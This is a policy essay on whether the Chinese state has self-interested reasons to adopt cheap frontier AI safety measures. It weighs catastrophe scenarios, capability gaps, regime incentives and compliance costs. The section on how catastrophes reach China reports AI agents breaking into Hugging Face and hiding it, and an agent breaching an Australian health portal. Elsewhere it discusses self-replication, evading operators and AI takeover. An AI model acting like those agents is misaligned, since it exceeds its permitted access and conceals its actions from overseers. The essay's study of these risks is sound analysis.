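# Whether the Chinese state has its own reasons to adopt cheap safety measures for frontier AI

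## The argument and its premises

The self-interest argument is that the Chinese state has a reason of its own to adopt cheap safety measures for frontier artificial intelligence (AI), apart from foreign pressure or concern for other countries. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Researchers in both countries have warned that such a model could one day cause a disaster. It might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, for example, or there might be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct it or shut it down. A large enough disaster would harm China no matter where the model was built, and the self-interest argument is based on this shared exposure.

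Miles Kodama, a researcher at Williams College in Massachusetts, made the argument in a few lines around the end of 2025, in an informal post about a paper he had written with James Zhang of Tsinghua University and four others. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for his co-authors. A global AI catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and damage the interests of China's rulers, he reasoned, so the Chinese Communist Party should favour a cheap measure that makes one less likely. (He added a less direct benefit, that stricter rules at home would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible.)

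Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) make a different case for the same measure in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper they presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 and revised for the FAccT conference in 2026. They argue that the measure would carry out goals Chinese authorities have already announced. A reader can accept this argument and doubt the one from self-interest, or the reverse, because a government may announce a goal for many reasons besides fear for its own safety.

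Written out in full, the self-interest argument has five premises:

1. A global AI catastrophe would seriously harm China's people and its rulers.
2. A given safety measure, if China adopted it, would make such a catastrophe less likely.
3. The measure is cheap.
4. The leadership can see this and is able to act on it.
5. Nothing else the state cares about outweighs it.

Kodama only briefly asserts the harm, the benefit and the low cost. He does give evidence that the state is able to act, which is that Chinese regulators already enforce far heavier rules on what chatbots may say. He does not discuss competing aims, such as keeping up with the United States, though they matter a good deal to his argument.

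A rough calculation shows how the premises depend on one another. Let L be the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on China, d the amount by which a safety measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, and C the measure's cost to the state. Self-interest favours the measure when d × L is greater than C. If L were 10 trillion yuan and the measure cut the probability by one in ten thousand (both numbers are invented), the measure would be worth up to 1 billion yuan. The state could therefore have reason to adopt it even if it thought a catastrophe unlikely. But d covers only the reduction that China's own action brings about, and if most of the danger comes from models built elsewhere, d may be tiny. The state may also be tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from other countries' precautions without taking its own. If C includes ground lost to American rivals, the measure is not cheap.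 It is clearer to let "cheap" refer to money, staff and delay, and to weigh rivalry under the fifth premise.

Three conclusions are easy to confuse: that the state has a reason to adopt the measure, that it could come to see that reason, and that it will act on it. The state has a reason if a catastrophe would hurt it and the measure would help and is cheap, even if nobody in Beijing has noticed. A driver with a failing brake has a reason to visit a garage even before he learns of the fault. Whether officials could come to see the reason depends on what reaches them, such as test results, advice from scientists they trust, or perhaps news of an accident. Whether the state will act is a prediction. Even if the leadership fully accepts the reason, it may put another aim first, or the measure may stall between ministries.

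Kodama claims that the Party *should* favour the measure, meaning that it has reasons to do so. A record of Chinese inaction would not refute this claim, though it would be strong evidence against a forecast that China will act. A new Chinese rule would not prove that this kind of self-interest had produced it, because regulators might have wanted the rule for censorship or prestige.

### What counts as a catastrophe

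The argument as stated works only if the event in question is a global AI catastrophe, meaning one in which AI does exceptional, lasting harm to many people across many countries, including China. Zhang and colleagues use a much lower threshold. They include exceptionally destructive events that persistently affect many people over a wide area, on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this is consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief and with the definition of catastrophic risk in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

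Human extinction, the outcome that some AI researchers fear most, would kill about 160 million times as many people as that limit of fifty deaths. Events in between range from a cyberattack that disables the hospitals of a single province, which could meet the paper's test without hurting anyone abroad, to an engineered pandemic that might kill millions of people on every continent.

The argument depends on where in this range the catastrophe falls. Disasters near the lower end are easier to believe in, and Chinese officials already plan for them. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But an accident that kills dozens of people does not harm China if it happens abroad, and does not threaten China's rulers even if it happens at home. A disaster near the upper end would endanger everyone, including the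 leadership, but its probability is disputed and no government has experience with one. An official who prepares for the smaller kind of disaster may not believe that the larger kind could happen.

### The proposed measure

Kodama has in mind a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's written commitment to test its models for named dangerous capabilities and to take set precautions when a model reaches them. The tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something that could cause mass harm, such as help build a biological weapon or copy itself without permission. Some ask the model questions to probe its knowledge, some give it a multi-step task on a computer, and others compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without its help. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky described the general form as an "if-then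 commitment", meaning that if a model has capability X, then precaution Y must be in place. The form is attractive because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, provided an example in May 2025. Before launching Claude Opus 4, the company tested the model and could not clearly rule out that it had reached the threshold in Anthropic's policy for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore switched on protections it calls ASL-3. It tightened security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy, and strengthened the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model should refuse. Anthropic had not proved that the model was dangerous, and its policy did not require such proof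 before the protections were applied.

Much of the expense in such a scheme is contingent. The developer pays for the tests in any case, but pays for the heavier security only when a model crosses the threshold or comes too close to it.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies of this type. But companies can change their own policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put the requirement into binding rules.

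### How it would fit Chinese institutions

The proposal would pass through several Chinese bodies, which differ in rank and in what they look after.

- The leadership means the top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, above all Xi Jinping and the Politburo, as distinct from ministries, local governments and companies.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and issued the country's main rules on generative AI in 2023.
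- TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity and data protection, also writes AI safety standards, which give the rules their technical detail.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.
- Among the main developers are Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

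China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and in 2025 TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI developers and officials could do in each phase.

| Phase | Aim | Suggested steps for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely and plan for it | Frontier safety policies, with precautions tied to capability thresholds; shared information about threats |
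| Monitoring and early warning | Notice an emergency as early as possible | Regular dangerous capability evaluations; a watch for suspicious queries and for models replicating on their own |
| Response and rescue | Contain the harm | Restricted or suspended access to the model; reports to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Inquiries that do not assign blame; revised policies; drills |

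A frontier safety policy belongs almost wholly to the top two rows. The thresholds and the precautions attached to them are preparation. The authors compare the tests to the China Earthquake Administration's seismic stations, which give a warning before the damage. They want measures more like fire-resistant building codes than fire escapes, and they say the later phases need other tools.

The proposal is to enforce the measures through an existing registration process. Under the 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI model able to sway public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register the model with regulators. The Chinese word translated here as "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", so the assessment could in principle cover accidents as well as threats from enemies and unrest. A national standard that TC260 issued in April 2025 sets out two steps.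 First, the company keeps documents showing that it trained the model on compliant data, followed the rules on labelling that data and has a plan for monitoring the model in use. The model is then tested for 31 listed risks, most of which concern content, discrimination and individual rights.

Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the required documents and tests for catastrophic risk to the existing assessment. The policy would have to name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the precautions planned for each. For the tests, they suggest the suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has already built. A company that lacked the policy or failed the tests could not register its model. A February 2024 draft of the same standard set a partial precedent by telling developers to pay attention to long-term risks such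 as self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons.

A company registers a model when it wants to offer it to the public, so registration would not alert regulators to a powerful model that the company used only internally, however dangerous it was. The paper's other suggestion, a duty in a future national AI law, could cover such models too.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

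How much such a policy could achieve depends partly on how capable Chinese models are. If they were many years behind American models, tests for dangerous capabilities would find nothing for a long time. Kodama put the American lead at a year at most and expected it to narrow over the next couple of years. He was therefore nearly as worried about a catastrophe from a Chinese model as from an American one.

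Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The data run to December 2025. The average lag is well within "a year at most", but the longest lag exceeded that limit by two months.

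Most estimates for 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models this way, so the comparison is an imperfect proxy for the gap between the countries. It would miss a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January.

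The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models of four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

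By the autumn, the lag on cyber was near the top of that range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap had widened.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ partly because they use different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. He suspects that Chinese developers, perhaps unintentionally, train their models towards the published questions. The American government's Center for AI Standards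 and Innovation, which also ran private tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was growing. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency may have a political agenda and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller when measured in test scores than in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure rests on one public leaderboard, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, a difference of a few points can represent several months of work.

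The 2026 estimates given in months therefore range from about four to about ten, within Kodama's ceiling. His forecast of a narrowing gap looks less secure. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the capabilities index. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as far as nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

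A lag of this length gives Chinese regulators some warning, because a dangerous capability will probably show up in an American model first, but it does not make the Chinese models harmless. Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, scored 143 on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba released two months later scored 145, a difference within the margin of error. The index measures general ability, not knowledge of weapons, so the similar scores do not show that the Qwen model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but they are a reason to test whether it would. The evidence on hacking is more direct. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, working on its own, built functioning attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

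## Who in China a global AI catastrophe would harm

A global AI catastrophe would, by definition, harm people in China. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues for cooperation on the grounds that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could threaten all of humanity. Pekingnology reports that two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined a Capitol Hill discussion in spring 2026 about risks that no country can manage alone.

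The self-interest argument is about the state, and harm to a country's people does not always harm the state. Kodama mentions Chinese people and the interests of China's rulers together, without asking how closely the two are linked. A catastrophe could take lives, health and income from the population. It could also kill China's rulers, or end the Party's rule, which might happen even if nobody died.

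### Why rulers may not share the public's losses

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, offers one explanation of why some governments protect their people badly. Every leader depends on a winning coalition, the supporters the leader cannot do without. In a democracy this coalition is large, and the cheapest way to keep it loyal is through public goods such as flood defences, which benefit everyone. An autocrat needs only a small coalition and can reward its members directly, with jobs or contracts. Spending on public protection leaves less money for these rewards. Coalition members also have little reason to defect, because a new leader might replace them.

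Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested the theory with data on disasters, protest counts and the dates on which leaders entered and left office. In democracies, a disaster had little effect on the leader's survival unless many people died. In autocracies, the number of deaths made little difference, but disasters themselves led to more protests and shortened leaders' time in office. They attribute this to the way a disaster crowds angry people together, often in camps, and can weaken the forces that would normally break up a protest. After Cyclone Nargis hit Burma in 2008, the army began to disperse survivors from camps, schools and monasteries within a week.

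More people also die in disasters under autocracies. NYU Alumni Magazine illustrates this with two earthquakes in Peru. One in 1970, under military rule, killed 66,000 people, and a stronger one in 2001, under a democracy, killed fewer than 150, though the country was about as rich in both years. The type of government wasn't the only difference, since the 1970 earthquake brought part of a mountain down on the town of Yungay. But the pattern holds across many countries.

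Quiroz Flores and Smith see the same political calculation in China. They say the government mounted a large relief effort after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake because it feared protest in a politically and economically powerful area, but gave only half-hearted help after a 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai. This is weak evidence, because the Sichuan earthquake killed about 25 times as many people, which would justify a larger effort under any government.

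These findings concern events that no government can stop, such as earthquakes, where the state can affect only how many people die. They suggest that China's rulers could let many people die without losing office, which seems to weaken the self-interest argument. But a government may be able to prevent an AI catastrophe altogether, and the evidence suggests that autocrats have good reason to fear the event itself. Their incentive to prevent one may therefore be stronger than their incentive to save lives once it has begun.

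Autocrats also take more care when a danger reaches their own circle. Quiroz Flores, in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, examined where governments install sea-level stations, which monitor ocean hazards. Governments of every type installed more stations when the capital was near the coast, and autocrats invested heavily when members of their ruling coalition faced coastal risks. A severe pandemic would reach Beijing as well as the provinces.

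Selectorate theory deals less with what the public thinks of its rulers. The Party does not face competitive elections, and many scholars hold that it relies on performance legitimacy, a claim to rule based on results such as growth and order. In *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao discusses performance legitimacy alongside the ancient Mandate of Heaven and considers it "intrinsically unstable". The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy* explains his point that a government that rules by promising results is in trouble when it fails to deliver them.

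Public support for the Party is high. Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate*, cites the political scientist Wenfang Tang's finding that Chinese respondents consistently showed among the highest levels of political support of any country with survey data. She cautions that people can approve of their leaders without thinking the regime has a moral right to rule. If that is true in China, support might not last through a disaster that people blamed on the government. But the Chinese state can also change course when a policy goes wrong, and *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes part of the country's economic success to this ability.

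China's Covid lockdowns caused the Party more trouble than the deaths that followed them. In November 2022, after nearly three years of restrictions, people protested in many cities, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down. The government lifted most of the controls the next month. By several outside estimates, more than a million people died in the wave of infections that followed, but there were no comparable protests over those deaths.

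### How each kind of catastrophe would reach China

An engineered pandemic would reach China through infected travellers. The government closed the borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and quarantined arrivals until January 2023. These measures, along with lockdowns and mass testing, kept deaths down for about two years, until the more contagious Omicron variant became too hard to contain. Closing the borders can delay an outbreak, which helps a great deal if a vaccine arrives in the meantime, but it fails if the disease has already spread unnoticed. Leaders can isolate themselves and get the best treatment, but most are in their sixties and seventies, ages at which many infections are more dangerous.

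How far a cyberattack would spread into China depends on the software it exploits. The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, but it does not make computers inside China secure. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, locked computers at Chinese universities and stopped many petrol stations from taking electronic payments. A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide in July 2024, but it did less damage in China because few Chinese organisations used the company's product.

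A cyberattack would count as a global catastrophe only if it disabled power, water or hospitals over a wide area for a long time. The leadership would probably have backup power and communications. But officials rely on digital networks to watch and censor the public, so a long outage could loosen the Party's control even if few people died.

Loss of control could reach China in a similar way, if an AI system broke into foreign computers or copied itself onto them. VOA describes two reported break-ins from 2026 in an article on plans for the United States and China to warn each other of such incidents. Nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data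 portal. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

Both incidents were far from catastrophes. The Australian one is clearer evidence that harm crosses borders, since an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so that breach is better evidence that agents can act outside the limits their operators intended. Neither incident shows that an agent could spread through Chinese networks or keep running after its operators tried to stop it. The Chinese authorities could cut the country's connections abroad, which would help if they noticed the danger before copies of the system were running inside China. If an AI became capable enough to take power from governments everywhere,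 cutting those connections would at best delay it.

An accidental war could harm China faster than any other AI catastrophe. It could start if an AI system gave a false warning of an attack, or if an AI-driven intrusion into military networks looked like the start of one. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach the leaders of the United States and China.

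In a nuclear war with the United States, China's leaders would be targets. Deep shelters might keep them alive, but the country's cities and economy would be ruined. Even if China stayed out of a nuclear war between other countries, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cut harvests across the northern hemisphere.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether very advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If it upset the nuclear balance, Beijing would have most to fear from another state. If it spread destructive capabilities, a small group with no army could also threaten China, and missiles would do little to deter such a group.

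*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A global public good benefits people in every country, whether or not they helped pay for it. Protection against pandemics and nuclear war fits this definition well, but protection against cyberattacks fits it less well, because an attack can do great damage in countries that use the same software and hardly affect others.

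### Tegmark's argument from control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that the Party's wish to stay in power should itself make it cautious. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He believes researchers are closer to building AGI than to finding a way to control it. He explains in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that such a system would be better than humans at AI research, and so could improve and copy itself.

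Tegmark argues that the race to AGI differs from an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose heavily if either one finishes. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he told a conference in Lisbon in November 2024 that no government, including China's, had an incentive to build AGI that would take away its power. The following month, CNBC's *China’s AI balancing act* reported an interview in which he said the Chinese government would have this reason not to build such AGI even if the United States did not exist.

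Tegmark also told CNBC a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk apparently told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would control the country in place of the Party, and they reacted strongly. Tegmark said that China's first AI regulations came out less than a month later. CNBC asked the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla for comment but reported no confirmation. The timing is weak evidence that Musk's warning prompted the regulations, because Chinese regulators had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and the generative AI rules they drafted in 2023 dealt largely with content.

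Tegmark's conclusion is also more demanding than Kodama's. He wants countries to hold back any AGI they cannot control, which would mean giving up large benefits if AGI turned out to be safe and useful. And if both sides lose no matter who builds AGI first, a Chinese ban would protect the Party only from AGI built in China. Tegmark answers that the United States has the same selfish reason to set safety standards at home, and that once both countries had done so, they would want to stop others, such as North Korea, from building AGI.

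The argument fails if the Party expects to keep control. An AGI that obeyed the Party could help it censor, watch and police the country, so the same desire for power would be a reason to build one. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, and all had proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it could do at home.

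The Party's record of controlling technology companies gives it reason for confidence. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) describes how regulators stopped the share offering of Jack Ma's Ant Group when the company grew too powerful, then forced it to restructure. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he was almost certain DeepSeek had people at its headquarters who could "pull the plug", as every major Chinese internet company does. He said they might do so if, for example, AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spread faster than censors could remove it.

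The Chinese state can control companies and their services without being able to control a highly capable AI. Officials could reach Ant Group's owner and offices, and a company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. These methods help little with a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or with a system that has copied itself abroad. The Communist Party is used to controlling the internet, so it might overestimate how well its methods would work on AGI.

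The Chinese state might also relax its controls to help the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then a looser period when the government wanted growth. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes a related dilemma, in which safety measures meant to contain AI's risks could slow its progress.

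Schaefer's reply is a good reason to doubt that China will give up AGI, but it is a weaker argument against cheap safety measures. Leaders who plan to build powerful AI and stay in charge of it would still want to know whether a model could copy itself or evade its operators, and dangerous capability evaluations test for these abilities.

### Five hard cases

The table gives a rough judgement of who would lose in five cases, from a pandemic to one with no accident at all.

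| Case | Population | Leaders' personal safety | Party's hold on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic made with an open-weight model | Severe harm | Some danger | At risk from disorder |
| Disaster confined to the United States | Mainly economic harm | Little danger | Little harm, perhaps a gain |
| Disaster that the rulers survive and the people do not | Severe harm | Little danger | Depends on what is left of the state |
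| AI that loosens the Party's control | Little harm, perhaps a gain | Little physical danger | Direct harm |
| American dominance through AI | Uncertain | Little physical danger | Possibly severe harm |

A pandemic made with an open-weight model fits the self-interest argument best. Someone outside China could download a model, remove its safeguards and use it to make a pathogen. The disease could reach China even if a Chinese company had released the model, in which case foreign governments would also blame Beijing. The government might have to choose between lockdowns, which set off protests in 2022, and a very high death toll. Leaders could shelter from the disease for a while, but they could not protect the soldiers, officials and workers their power depends on.

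China would have a weaker selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster confined to the United States than to prevent a global one. If an AI-driven attack shut down much of the American power grid for weeks, Chinese exporters, who sold more than $400 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, would lose customers. A financial crisis could also spread, but this would not be a global catastrophe unless the damage went much further. The Party might even gain from a weakened rival and present the disaster as proof that its own system was safer. China would have more reason to prevent the attack if American leaders might mistake it for a Chinese one and retaliate.

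The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power through an enormous loss of life. Between 1959 and 1961, a famine caused largely by Mao Zedong's policies killed tens of millions of people. Mao gave up some control over the economy for a few years, but he led the Party until his death in 1976. A ruler who cared only about staying in office might therefore accept a risk that would horrify the public.

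Even rulers who survived a disaster would need a working state. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population would kill about 140 million people, and nobody knows whether the army and the food supply would keep functioning. Leaders may also care about their families, their country's strength or the lives of its people for their own sake. The self-interest argument doesn't require selfless rulers, as long as the disaster threatens something they value. But they might give less weight to a disaster they expected to survive in office.

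**An AI could loosen the Party's control without killing anyone.** A popular chatbot might spread banned political ideas, or a faction inside the Party might use AI to take power from the leadership. Shih thinks the Party is very afraid of such a takeover. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes strict rules on chatbots as a response to the fear that AI could destabilise society. The public might not suffer, and could even gain some freedom. The Party would have a strong reason to act, but tests for political content would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some tools, such as the power to suspend a service quickly, would serve both political control and public safety.

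The Chinese Communist Party may be most afraid that the United States will build very capable AI, keep it under control and use it to gain a lasting military and economic lead. This could happen without any global catastrophe, and some Americans openly hope for something like it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who describes a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and isolate its worst adversaries until they gave up competing. Amodei suggests that the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The Party has spent decades trying to avoid the same fate.

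The effect on ordinary Chinese people is hard to predict, since it would depend on how the United States used its power and how the Party responded. But a leadership that feared this outcome above all could see any safety measure that slowed Chinese developers as increasing the danger.

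## What makes a safety measure cheap

Kodama calls a frontier safety policy cheap but doesn't estimate its cost. Whether he is right depends on what the policy would require developers to do. A few weeks of testing costs little, but keeping a finished model off the market could be very expensive.

### Four kinds of cost

Money, staff and delay are the obvious costs of a safety measure. Chinese officials would also want to know whether it gave away secrets or weakened China's position abroad. The costs fall under four heads:

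- Money and computing power pay for testers, security staff and the chips that run the tests.
- Delay is the time a measure adds before a company can release a model or start training the next one.
- Disclosure of secrets happens when a company has to describe its methods, or its model's weaknesses, to regulators, outside testers or the public.
- Loss of commercial or diplomatic position means fewer customers or less influence abroad.

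Ground lost to American rivals might be a bigger loss than any of these, but it counts under the fifth premise.

Companies would pay most of the cost of safety measures. The state would pay directly only for its regulators, though it would also care about losses to companies it relies on for growth and prestige.

The table ranks six measures from cheapest to most expensive. The ratings are rough judgements for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

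| Measure | Money and computing power | Delay | Disclosure of secrets | Commercial or diplomatic position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Very low | None | Some | Low, apart from embarrassment |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Low | Days to weeks | Low if results stay confidential | Low |
| Written frontier safety policy | Low | None until a model crosses a threshold | Low | Low until a model crosses a threshold |
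| Protection of model weights | Moderate, high against foreign spies | Some, because it slows researchers down | None | Low |
| Withholding weights from release | Moderate, for chips to serve users | None for the company's own service | None | High |
| Pause in training | Moderate | High | Low | High if the pause is long |

Incident reporting is cheap because the company already has the information. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 53*, 2025). The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, since a report could help a competitor or an attacker. Chinese companies may have a further concern. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the Chinese government's overlapping roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI, and a start-up may not want to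 describe a flaw to officials who have a stake in its rival. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses a related fear by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The cost of testing a model for dangerous capabilities depends on the method. A computer can run and mark a set of biology questions in hours, but a study of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task needs volunteers, supervision and often weeks of work. Open-weight models need extra tests, because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge.

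A written policy costs little more than the tests it requires, but it ranks as more expensive because it can commit the developer to the costlier measures further down the table.

Protecting model weights costs more, but it benefits the company because the security measures that stop a terrorist also stop a commercial thief. If a developer plans to publish its weights, though, the protection matters only until release.

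### Published estimates

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the American blogger Scott Alexander estimated what SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill would cost AI developers. These mainly require large developers to publish a safety policy, test for abilities that could cause mass casualties and tell the government about dangerous results. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed a large company would need $25 million. He put the cost of training OpenAI's next major model at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to that cost.

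People at AI companies told Alexander that the true figure was probably ten times higher, about 1 per cent of training costs, because most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. He thought the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent.

Alexander was arguing that safety rules would not make America lose its lead, and his result depends heavily on his guess about training costs. If the model cost $2.5 billion to train, the same tests would add 1 per cent, not counting any delay.

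His percentages do not carry over directly to China. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model it released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A testing budget of $25 million a year would be more than four times that. Chinese developers may also have fewer chips to spare. Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and a test that needs a fixed amount of computing power takes up ten times the share for a developer that has a tenth as much. Chinese companies cannot fully solve this by spending more, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

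Other differences would lower costs in China. Salaries are lower, and developers would not each have to design their own tests, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built a suite. Developers also already have staff who prepare models for the existing content tests. A Chinese developer might therefore spend the equivalent of a few per cent of its training costs, but this estimate is a guess that rests on another guess.

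The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) shows how the compliance burden changes with the size of the model. The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft would have required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. For the internal evaluations, the analysis assumed five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries.

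| Computing power used in training (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows about 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the compliance cost less than doubles. Compliance therefore takes up a larger share of a small developer's investment, which is a reason to apply the rules only to the largest models. China's biggest models may already be near the bottom row. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Chinese ministries used 10²⁶ operations as one threshold in draft rules that October, which suggests the ministries expect Chinese companies to train models of that size.

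The Future Society's figures are probably too low for 2026. Its cost estimate for internal tests counts only salaries, not computing power or delay, and developers now test for more dangers than they did in 2023.

Official assessments mostly count what the government will spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated the bill's costs to state agencies and discussed costs to the courts, but gave no figure for developers. The bill's supporters told the state senate that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it. The supporters' argument is weaker in China, where fewer companies publish safety policies or test results.

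Regulators themselves are inexpensive. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor proposed $618,000 and two posts at the state's emergency office to run SB 53's reporting system, and $2.2 million and eight posts at its Department of Justice. Together these are less than 0.1 per cent of the two agencies' budgets. California leaves the testing to companies, so a Chinese regulator that checked the tests itself would need more people and would have to compete with Alibaba and DeepSeek for them.

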